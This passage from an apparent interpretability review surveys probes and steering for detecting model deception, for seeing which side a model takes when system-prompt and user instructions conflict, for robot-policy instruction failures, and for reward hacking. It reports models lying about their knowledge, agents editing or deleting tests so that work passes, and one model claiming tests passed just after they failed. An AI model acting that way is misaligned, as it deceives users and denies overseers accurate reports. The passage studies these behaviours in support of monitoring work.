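Almost every earlier probe failed on compliance. The one exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", ranked answers backwards in the first column and got every pair backwards on persona belief. Reversing its sign would fix those scores but lower its compliance score to 0.04. The probes trained on plain statements and on role-play were also weak on persona belief. On the likelihood test, only the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored below chance, but four others scored between 0.59 and 0.72.

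The new probe differs mainly in its training pairs. Besides true and false statements, they include questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. For example, the instruction is to always answer no, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled honest although it disobeys the prompt, and "No" is labeled deceptive although the model gives it more than 99% probability. A probe that relies on obedience or likelihood mislabels these answers.

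The perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising, since the training pairs break the same associations. The scores on the characters are better evidence. Adding the forced answers to the training data of a probe trained on the same topics raised its AUROC after the character's prompt from 0.89 to 0.98. The probe did worse on fictional worlds, particularly in Gemma 3 27B, where its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.69.

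Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than the three properties the tests control caused that low score.

Even a perfect score on this test would not separate all four cases in the first table. The new probe learned to flag false statements whatever the reason for them, so role-play, obedience and lying should all trigger it. The test includes no honest mistakes, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly. A probe that tracks the model's beliefs should classify an honest mistake as true, much like the hallucinations that resemble true recall.

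### When two labels are identical

The forced answers help because telling the truth and obeying require different answers. Jayabahu studied what happens when the training data contain no such cases. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

| Who asks | True value | Answer the game requires |
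|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, perhaps because nobody has yet caught the model lying. In those trials (the first two rows), the true value and the required answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe for the truth and a probe for the required answer would receive the same activations with the same labels, so training would produce the same direction $w$ and offset $b$. Adding more ally trials would not separate the two probes, because their labels would still match.

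With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Any score that ranks the trials well by one label must rank them badly by the other:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The low score for the truth does not show that the model had hidden or lost it.

Jayabahu observed this in Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it deceived rivals every time. The game assigned new letters to the two values on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write. At the final layer, probes trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same activations.

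Aliasing makes a probe's meaning ambiguous, but it does not determine which label the probe will follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, one probe came from a standard version of the system prompt and another from a reworded version. On the reworded version, both probes scored perfectly with allies, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Good performance on honest data therefore did not predict how either probe would score on the rival trials.

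Some of the mixed probes' advantage could come from having about twice as many training examples. They may also be reading a stored copy of the secret value, since the prompt states it. Jayabahu addressed this second concern with a version in which the model has to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. The more serious practical limit is that the remedy needs labelled lies, which aren't available to someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying.

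The pairs of honest and dishonest instructions come close to the same problem. Let $d_h$ be the share of responses in which the model lies after the honest instruction, and $d_d$ the share after the dishonest one. With equal numbers of both, the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

If a model lies in 5% of cases when told to be honest and 90% when told to lie, and the two instructions are used equally often, then labels based on the instruction match labels based on whether the model lied in 92.5% of cases. The more often the model follows the instruction, the harder it is to use the data to distinguish lying from being told to lie.

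### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Outside the laboratory, the lies that matter most are those a model tells without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these spontaneous lies with instructed ones in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, which the user then asked about. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model judged whether the response was honest.

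| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed (best version) | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the task was to identify the type of lie. A classifier trained on instructed responses recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It labelled nearly all honest responses correctly, so it mostly predicted "honest". The classifier trained on spontaneous responses recognized 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

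Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe has to learn something more general. Another explanation is aliasing, because the label in the instructed set always matches the instruction. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, which the spontaneous prompts lack.

The directions from honest to deceptive responses were somewhat similar in the two settings. At layer 35, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions.

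No type of lie is generally better than the others for training probes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. At the earlier of two layers, the best training data was exaggerations when the model had to convince someone of something false about itself, fabrications on hazardous multiple-choice questions, and omissions when the model denied hazardous knowledge. Training on all three types together never gave the best result.

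Probes also scored far below chance when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at the earlier layer and 0.13 at the later one, although a probe trained on these denials reached at least 0.94. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. But Jayabahu's argument applies here too, because a probe also scores below chance if it tracks some other property that accompanies lying in its training data but honesty in the test data.

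### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Wording is one such property. In this part of Liars' Bench, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers admit having it. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) calculated that checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without access to activations, separates the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

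They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The reply was a lie in 78 cases and true in 112. They first tried persona directions, each computed as the model's average activation when playing deceptive characters minus its average when playing honest ones. Three of these directions had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions can do this well because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the topics alone make the activations differ.

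A second method looked for the missing knowledge directly. Al Zami and colleagues had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same two denials after every question and took the difference between the average activations. This knowledge direction separated lies from identical honest denials better than random directions in three of four models:

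| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper end of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The margin for Qwen is small, and the Gemma test had only 34 lies. The results for Llama and Mistral suggest that activations at a denial can reveal whether the model has the answer, though topic differences may still explain some of the score. On the same Llama replies, an ordinary supervised probe did about as well (0.779).

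### A stable belief, then pressure

Comparing two answers to one question removes the difference in topic. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this with multiple-choice exam questions:

1. They asked the model each question ten times without any pressure, and kept it only if all ten responses chose the same letter. That letter counts as the model's belief.
2. They asked again with a hint, in the form of an answer key, that pushed the model towards another letter.
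3. They sampled up to 16 responses to this prompt to find one that kept the original letter and one that switched. The first counts as honest and the second as deceptive.
4. They removed the reasoning, excluded answers that mentioned the key, and added a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The final score was the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

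This left between 197 and 601 questions per model. The label does not depend on the correct answer. If a model chooses B ten times and the correct answer is C, B is an honest mistake and is labeled honest, while switching to C under pressure is labeled deceptive.

The probes were trained on about 153,000 other transcripts, nearly all written by other models. About half of these contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. The most complex probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once, performed almost perfectly on the hinted questions in Qwen3.5-9B and larger Qwen models. A much simpler measure, the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" on the follow-up question, also performed almost perfectly in those models. The probe had a clear advantage only in Qwen3.5-2B and the two smaller Nemotron models. For the larger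 Qwen models, the experiment therefore doesn't show that the activations reveal more than the model's own answer would.

Ten matching answers also show only what the model believed before it saw the key. The key is evidence, so the model may sincerely change its mind after seeing it. The follow-up question partly avoids this problem, because "Yes" is false if the key changed the answer, even if the model now believes the new answer. But in that case the probe detects whether the model followed the key, not whether it lied about the exam question.

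A model's beliefs can also depend on the character it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, their probe caught 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model made them to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not believe it has the goal of promoting the company. If so, the same weights produce a lie to enterprise customers and a sincere denial to free users. But the probe would also give this result if it didn't work on the free-tier persona.

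### Detecting a lie and changing it

Steering can test whether a model uses the detected information to produce its output. Several of the directions that detect best have little effect on behaviour when used for steering.

In the secret-value game, the mixed probe recovered the true value perfectly. But when Jayabahu added its direction to the activations of the fully deceptive Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. Jayabahu also compared this direction with the one trained on allies alone, using a version of Gemma that was only instructed to deceive. On rival trials where the true value was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% across different strengths of the mixed direction, and from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction. The ally-only probe misread the true value with rivals, perhaps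 because it tracked the answer the model was about to give, which would also explain why its direction influenced the answer more. Because each added vector was the same on every trial, it may only have made the answer "1" more or less likely.

Al Zami and colleagues found a similar split in 27 role-play scenarios that gave Llama a reason to hide an awkward fact. A supervised probe detected separate, held-out lies with an AUROC of 0.971, but steering along its direction changed the disclosure rate by only 9 percentage points, and the interval included zero. Steering along a persona direction lowered the rate from 48% to 20%. Those answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have worked by changing the role the model was playing. One AI model judged all the answers without knowing which direction had produced them.

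The position of the activation also matters. In Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, a probe at the last token of the prompt could barely predict deception (AUROC 0.60), while probes on the response did well. For steering, directions taken from the last prompt token worked better. The model responded honestly to 97% of the spontaneous prompts that had produced fabrications after steering away from the instructed direction, and to 86% after steering away from the spontaneous one. Steering with random directions produced honest responses to 35%, so much of the behaviour was easy to disrupt, but the other two directions worked far more often.

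At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions from that token were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. If they are also almost perpendicular in the layers that Luikham steered, two largely unrelated changes can both make the model more honest, so success with one does not identify the cause of the original lie. Steering along the instructed direction might work much like adding or removing an order to deceive. That would control the model without explaining why it deceives when it has no such order.

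The exam questions are a better starting point for finding the cause because both runs have the same question and hint, although researchers can compare only what follows the first token that differs. They could copy activations from a response that kept its original answer into one that switched, and count how often this restores the original answer. They would also need to try activations from responses to other questions, to check that the patch does not just copy over an answer letter.

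## Instructions that are understood but not followed

A lie detector can go wrong by tracking whether the model obeyed its prompt, but in many other tasks obedience is what needs checking. A specification failure is an output that does not do what the instruction or stated objective required, however skilful it is otherwise. For example, a robot asked for the milk may place the ketchup neatly in the basket.

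Such a failure can have three causes. The model may have no internal representation of the instruction. It may represent the instruction but follow something else, such as a conflicting instruction or a habit from training. Or it may satisfy the literal objective without achieving its purpose, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test so that all the remaining tests pass.

A probe can show that the model represents the instruction, but models often don't use information that a probe can decode. To show that a competing influence overrode the instruction, researchers have to strengthen the instruction's effect or weaken the competing one and see the behaviour change. To detect gaming, they need a second standard of success, because a run that games the stated standard still meets it.

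### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of instructions that a model cannot both follow, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain English. They put one instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. A program checked which instruction each response followed. With 50 tasks and 25 combinations of phrasing, this gave about 100,000 conflicts per model.

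When only one instruction was present, each of the eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B followed it least often, although it could follow the instructions when they appeared alone.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained linear probes on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which side would win, using equal numbers of examples with each outcome.

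| Predictor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best probe, with shuffled labels | 0.49–0.50 |
| Metadata only: the pair, its phrasing and its arrangement | 0.80 |
| Difference of means | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |
| Difference of means, adjusted for how dimensions vary together | 0.97 |

The metadata classifier doesn't use the activations. It does well because the model follows the system prompt much more often for some pairs than for others, so a probe that detected only the type of conflict could also reach about 0.80. The plain difference of means adds almost nothing to that baseline, while the best probe adds 17 percentage points.

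Even 0.80 may be too low a reference point. The classifier adds up separate effects for the pair and the arrangement, so it cannot learn, for instance, that a model tends to answer in plain English rather than JSON, whichever side each instruction comes from. A table with one entry for each pair in each arrangement could capture such tendencies.

Results from two other models suggest that probe performance depends heavily on the type of conflict. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93 on all the conflicts together, but averaged 0.68 and 0.65 within single categories of instruction. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained the probes on one category and tested them on another, the averages were 0.50 and 0.56. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. Qwen's 0.95 also comes from the last token of the finished response, where the activations can reflect what the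 model has already written.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they steered Llama on four of the pairs, in both arrangements. They counted only coherent responses, because under one setting Llama had appeared to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time while 98.3% of its output was repetition. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of responses. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one from each pair, raised this to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average produced a rate of 39.5%, while none of the four directions alone produced more than 26%. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes on these pairs produced only 15.6%.

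Steering with the average direction did not always make the model follow the system prompt. When the system prompt specified plain English and the user specified JSON, the model followed the system prompt 85% of the time, but when the instructions were swapped, it almost never did. The results for the tense pair were similarly one-sided. In these cases, the steering may just push the model towards plain English or away from the past tense. The tense checker also counted any response without past-tense verbs as present tense, including some in the future tense.

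The other two pairs are better evidence, because the model followed the system prompt's instruction more than 65% of the time in both arrangements. With the same vector, the model opened with "Hello" when that was the system prompt's instruction and with "Greetings" when the instruction was changed to that. A fixed vector cannot account for both greetings, so the system prompt's instruction must have been available inside the model even though the model normally followed the user's instead.

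### The right word, the wrong object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Each scene had several objects within the robot's reach, including the one it was originally told to pick up. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk.

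| Policy | Setting | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The policies do make some use of language. On the simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original instruction and 64.9% when a random sentence replaced it. But when random nouns replaced the object names, it still completed the original task 96.6% of the time. Its success seems to depend on the text looking like an instruction, but hardly on the object's name.

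A linear probe nevertheless identified the instructed target almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T, both before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks. The probe's input was the average activation over the instruction's tokens, which include the target's name. The instructions all used one template and differed only in that name, and there were only 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 with the real robot. A probe on the input vectors of the words should therefore do about as well. The result shows that the name is not lost inside the policy, but it does not show that the policy connects the word "milk" with the milk in the image.

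*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for that connection in OpenWAM, a world action model, which predicts future video frames along with the robot's movements. The probe reads the activation for one image patch at a time and classifies the patch as showing either the instructed object or another candidate. Changing the instruction swaps the labels but leaves the image the same, so a probe whose output doesn't depend on the instruction scores 50%.

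Averaged over 270 places in the network, a linear probe for the instruction scored 51.5% on the original OpenWAM, which rarely follows a changed instruction. It scored 77.5% on a version fine-tuned on demonstrations that pair one scene with several instructions. The probe's scenes came from the same collection as those demonstrations, which may have inflated that score. On 15 separate scenes, a version with less fine-tuning scored 65.9% and the original 51.4%. A linear probe can therefore recover almost nothing about the instruction from where the original model represents the objects. A near-perfect probe score on the instruction's own tokens would not reveal this.

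If the trace guides the robot, it should be clearer for instructions that the robot carries out more often. Ji and colleagues checked this for 36 instructions with 20 attempts at each. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and success rate was 0.32 in the original model and 0.33 in the fine-tuned one, and both intervals included zero. Pooling the two models gave a correlation of 0.52, partly because the fine-tuned model has both higher probe scores and more successes. In a regression that allowed for this difference, the association was positive but barely significant (p = 0.045). The probe also uses only the first image, so it cannot explain why some attempts at an instruction succeed and others fail.

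The interventions had much clearer results. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and let $x^{A}_{B}$ be the activation at object B's patches when the instruction names A. Ji and colleagues define the instruction signal as

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x^{A}_{A} - x^{A}_{B}) - (x^{B}_{A} - x^{B}_{B})\right]$$

The objects' appearance and the model's habitual preference for one of them are the same under both instructions. If the parts of the activation add up, subtracting the activation under one instruction from the activation under the other cancels these parts and leaves the part that depends on the instruction.

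Adding 32 times this signal at the instructed object's patches raised the original model's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the signal associated with the habitual target to the instructed object had a similar effect (50.8%). The stages that choose the movement therefore respond to both signals. But both interventions require specifying which patches show the right object, so they supply its location and might work even if the model barely represented it. The first intervention also uses a signal far stronger than any the model produces by itself.

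A training experiment avoids both problems. Ji and colleagues trained OpenWAM to mark the instructed object in the image, without demonstrating any movements for the new instructions. OpenWAM's success rate on a benchmark of changed instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The gain was smaller in LingBot-VA, from 12.3% to 29.8%. At one layer of OpenWAM, the average instruction signal grew about fourfold in length, while its direction stayed almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.90). This suggests that the original signal was usable but too weak to overcome the model's habit, although training also changed the rest of the model.

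### Before and after the first mistake

A robot can also choose the right object and then fumble the grasp. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failures that develop during an attempt. They tested π0.5 on four long simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls. The policy plans its movements in chunks of 50 steps. For each failed attempt, GPT-5.5 looked at one image per chunk and marked the chunk in which the first visible mistake began. Its choice was within one chunk of a human's in 80% of 200 attempts, and within two chunks in 95%.

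The researchers then trained linear probes to distinguish the chunks before the mistake from those at or after it, keeping each attempt entirely in either the training or the test data.

| Input to the probe | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Activations just before the action output | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Predicted movements | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.51 | 0.52 |

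All the chunks come from failed attempts, which rules out the explanation that some tasks are harder than others. But the chunks after the mistake also come later in the attempt, and the images show how far the task has progressed. The shuffled labels do not control for this, and Yu and colleagues do not report how well the chunk number alone would distinguish chunks before the mistake from those after it.

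We can estimate it. Let $x$ be a chunk's position in the attempt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and suppose the first mistake is equally likely to occur at any point. A chunk at position $x$ then comes after the mistake with probability $x$. Chunks after the mistake have density $2x$, and chunks before it have density $2(1-x)$. The probability that a random chunk from after a mistake has a later position than a random one from before a mistake is

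$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2x\,(2x - x^2)\,dx = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Calling everything in the second half of the attempt a failure gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. This is almost exactly the best probe's result, so elapsed time could explain the entire contrast. That does not prove the probe relies on time, because real mistakes may not be evenly spread. Time alone would predict them even better if they cluster around one difficult moment, and worse if they mostly happen near the very start or end. A fair test would compare chunks from the same position in different attempts at the same task, some before the mistake and some after it. The existing recordings should be enough for this.

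FailPatch also uses the contrast to repair the policy. It adds a small network, the router, which reads the activation and either leaves it alone or applies one of eight learned corrections. The corrections are trained on successful demonstrations to capture useful movements, and the router is trained on failed attempts to recognize when a correction is needed. The training rewards corrections that bring the activation closer to similar activations from successful attempts at the same task.

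Average success in simulation rose from 49.5% to 60.5%, while the same added network trained only on demonstrations reached 49.25%. On three tasks with a real robot, success rose from 41.1% to 57.8%. The failed attempts clearly helped, since success in simulation grew from 53.0% with ten of them per task to 60.5% with fifty. But the improvement does not show that the probe found what caused the mistakes, because the method would probably still help if the router had partly learned to step in late in the task, when mistakes are more common.

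### Passing the tests without solving the task

Gaming is harder to study because a gamed solution is scored as a success. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) therefore uses both the score the model is trained on and a stricter score that reflects the task's purpose. A solution that gets at least 0.8 on both is an honest success, and one that gets at least 0.8 on the training score but less than 0.1 on the stricter score is a hack.

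The honest and gamed solutions should also come from the same model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) instead trained one version of a model on examples of gaming and another on ordinary instructions, then pooled their activations. A classifier can then score well by recognizing which version wrote the text.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the best-matched comparison. A single model, Qwen3-8B, wrote many solutions to each of several hundred programming problems. In one setting it could edit the visible tests, and in the other it could change only its own code. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a memorized output. A second model gave the same judgement on 95.9% of 107,035 attempts.

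Classifiers trained on the activations from the model's last turn were tested on new problems. The main measure was AUROC, computed within each problem and averaged over 239 problems. The best classifier, which also used simple features of the finished code, reached 0.997.

Jiang and colleagues count a shortcut as gaming even if it fails, for example because the model deletes one test but another still catches the bug. When the tests were editable, classifiers trained to detect only successful exploits did poorly at ranking attempted shortcuts above honest work, with AUROCs from 0.133 to 0.650. Classifiers trained on attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998.

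These scores show that the classifiers can recognize gaming, but they don't establish what causes it. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts changed the test file, so the classifier was often reading activations recorded while the model wrote an altered test. The classifiers can give a score before the turn is complete, but the study does not measure whether that warning comes before the shortcut begins. The honest group also mixes correct solutions with honest failures. To learn why the model starts to cheat, researchers would need to read the activations before the first tampering token and compare cheating separately with honest success and honest failure on the same problem.

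Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, come closer to this. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story. Activation along the resulting direction, which they call task badness, also rose when a prompt included a higher count of failed attempts at a fix, but not when it included a longer test time.

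They then followed Qwen3.6-27B on programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so the model can pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs that never cheated, it rose by only 0.2 points over the matching turns. This comparison controls for elapsed time better than the robot study does, although it uses the same reference point for every non-cheating run, the median turn at which the others cheated. The size of the rise separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77. The level of task badness is a poor warning sign, because 73% of the non-cheating runs at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

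On solvable problems where the model could call a forbidden function to get the answer, task badness in GPT-OSS-20B was higher in cheating runs than in honest solutions, but did not differ between cheating runs and honest failures. Comparing cheating runs only with honest solutions would have made the task badness direction look like a sign of cheating. In Qwen, task badness was higher before cheating than in honest failures on the same problem, but Qwen cheated in only five of those runs.

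Steering gives better evidence that the state affects cheating. On one impossible task, subtracting the direction at a quarter of the activation's length cut Qwen's cheating rate from 97% to 39%. On another, adding it at the same strength raised the rate from 41% to 87%. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise. With the direction subtracted, the model still recognized that the tests were contradictory, but the runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. The prompt had told the model not to tamper with the tests, so this kind of gaming also breaks a direct instruction. The steering seems to change how soon the model stops following that instruction.

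Doubling the dose eliminated cheating on the first task, but for a worse reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model kept reporting that the tests had passed, sometimes immediately after a message that they had failed. Counting only edited tests would have made the problem look completely solved.

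## How many successes and failures are needed

The comparison of cheating with honest failure in Qwen used only five cheating runs. Whether that is too few depends on the claim. A handful of failures can be enough to train a useful detector, and a single well-controlled patch can show that a component affects one output. But it can take thousands of runs to estimate the direction that separates failures from successes. Even then, the data may not identify particular neurons, because several can carry the same information.

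### Predicting failure

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, varied the number of training questions. Their difference-of-means direction worked well with as few as 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with all 48,540. Larger models needed fewer questions. These totals include both successes and failures, so if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a random sample of 160 contains only about 32 failures.

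The trivia direction stayed close to chance on GSM8K's word problems at every training size. A classifier built from it was 50% accurate on GSM8K, compared with 65% to 67% for one built from GSM8K itself, which has only about 8,000 problems. More trivia questions give a more precise estimate of the difference between easy and hard trivia, but that is the wrong contrast for word problems. Likewise, in the secret-value game, no number of honest trials could separate the truth from the required answer.

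### How noise tilts a direction

Suppose the average activations of failed and successful runs really differ by a vector $\delta$ of length $D$. A researcher estimates it from $n_1$ failures and $n_2$ successes, and the activations have $d$ dimensions, each with independent noise of variance $s^2$. In each dimension, the noise in a class average has variance $s^2/n$, and the noise in the difference between the two averages has variance $s^2(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$. Adding up the dimensions gives the expected squared length of the error $\varepsilon$:

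$$\hat\delta = \delta + \varepsilon, \qquad E\|\varepsilon\|^2 = d\,s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

In thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to $\delta$. The true difference and the error therefore form two sides of a right-angled triangle, with the estimate as the hypotenuse, and the typical cosine between the estimate and the truth is

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + d\,s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

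If the noise is also normally distributed, the AUROC on new runs is $\Phi\big(D\cos\theta/(s\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses $d = 4{,}096$, $s = 1$ and $D = 4$.

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With 100 examples per class, the estimated direction is mostly noise but still predicts failure well, because noise in irrelevant dimensions mostly averages out when the direction is used to score a new run. A good AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a direction is accurate enough to interpret or steer with. Two teams with separate samples of this size would get directions with a cosine of only about 0.16, the square of each direction's 0.40 cosine with the true direction. Researchers can check accuracy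 by estimating the direction separately on two halves of their data. The square root of the cosine between the two estimates is roughly each estimate's cosine with the true direction.

Real activations are correlated, so their noise is concentrated in certain directions. If each dimension still has variance $s^2$, the expected squared error is the same, but the squared error varies more from sample to sample, and the error is more likely to align with a meaningful property of the prompts. Suppose half of the total variance lies along a single direction that tracks prompt length and is perpendicular to $\delta$. With 100 examples per class, the error along that direction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}048 \times 0.02} = 6.4$, compared with a true difference of 4. In just over half of all samples, the estimate would have a larger component along the prompt-length direction than along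 the true difference. A probe that accounts for correlations can discount such a direction, but it must estimate those correlations from the same limited data.

Matched pairs reduce the noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun recorded Llama 2 7B's activations with the answer that shows the behaviour and with the answer that does not, then averaged the differences across questions. In most sets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. The 500 included the smaller sample, so even pure noise would have given a cosine of $\sqrt{100/500}$, or 0.45. Correcting for this overlap with the same simple noise model turns 0.9 into a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction.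 That is far above the 0.40 in the table, at least partly because subtracting two answers to the same question cancels most of the variation between questions, which separate collections of failures and successes don't allow.

Adding more successes helps only up to a point. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference-of-means direction falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of comparison examples $N$ grows, whatever their correlations. But the theorem treats the concept examples as fixed. If they are a sample of failures, their sampling error remains. In the formula above, letting $n_2$ grow without limit leaves only the $1/n_1$ term. Starting from equal numbers of successes and failures, unlimited successes help only as much as doubling both classes.

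### Uncertainty in an AUROC

Failures also limit how precisely researchers can measure a detector. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ from $n_F$ failures and $n_S$ successes:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_F-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_S-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_F\,n_S}}$$

Moghadasi and Ghaderi had 61 failures and 239 successes, and their probe on the raw residual stream scored 0.929. The standard error is 0.023, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.97. The probe scored only 0.002 higher than the top 100 features, which is far too small a difference to interpret. Both scores come from the same prompts, so the difference is more precise than either score. But even if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.010.

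With unlimited successes, the standard error would fall only from 0.0233 to 0.0228. Halving it would take about four times as many failures.

Having few failures can make the interval wide, as in Kirin's first test on logic puzzles. The test data had only about 19 incorrect answers, and adding activations to simpler predictors raised AUROC by 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 new questions, the gain was 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

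### Testing 24,576 features

With 24,576 features, the Holm correction's strictest threshold is about 0.000002, so a difference has to exceed 4.75 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest Cohen's $d$ that passes is roughly

$$4.75\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_F} + \frac{1}{n_S}}$$

The threshold is 0.68 for 61 failures and 239 successes, and 1.13 for the 19 failures and 236 successes without the word "keys". Slightly stricter tests, such as the one Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, raise both thresholds. A feature whose true effect is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time.

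To have an 80% chance of detecting a true $d$ of 0.5, a researcher needs about 63 examples per class when testing one feature chosen in advance. Testing all 24,576 features, with a correction for the number of tests, raises this to only about 250 per class.

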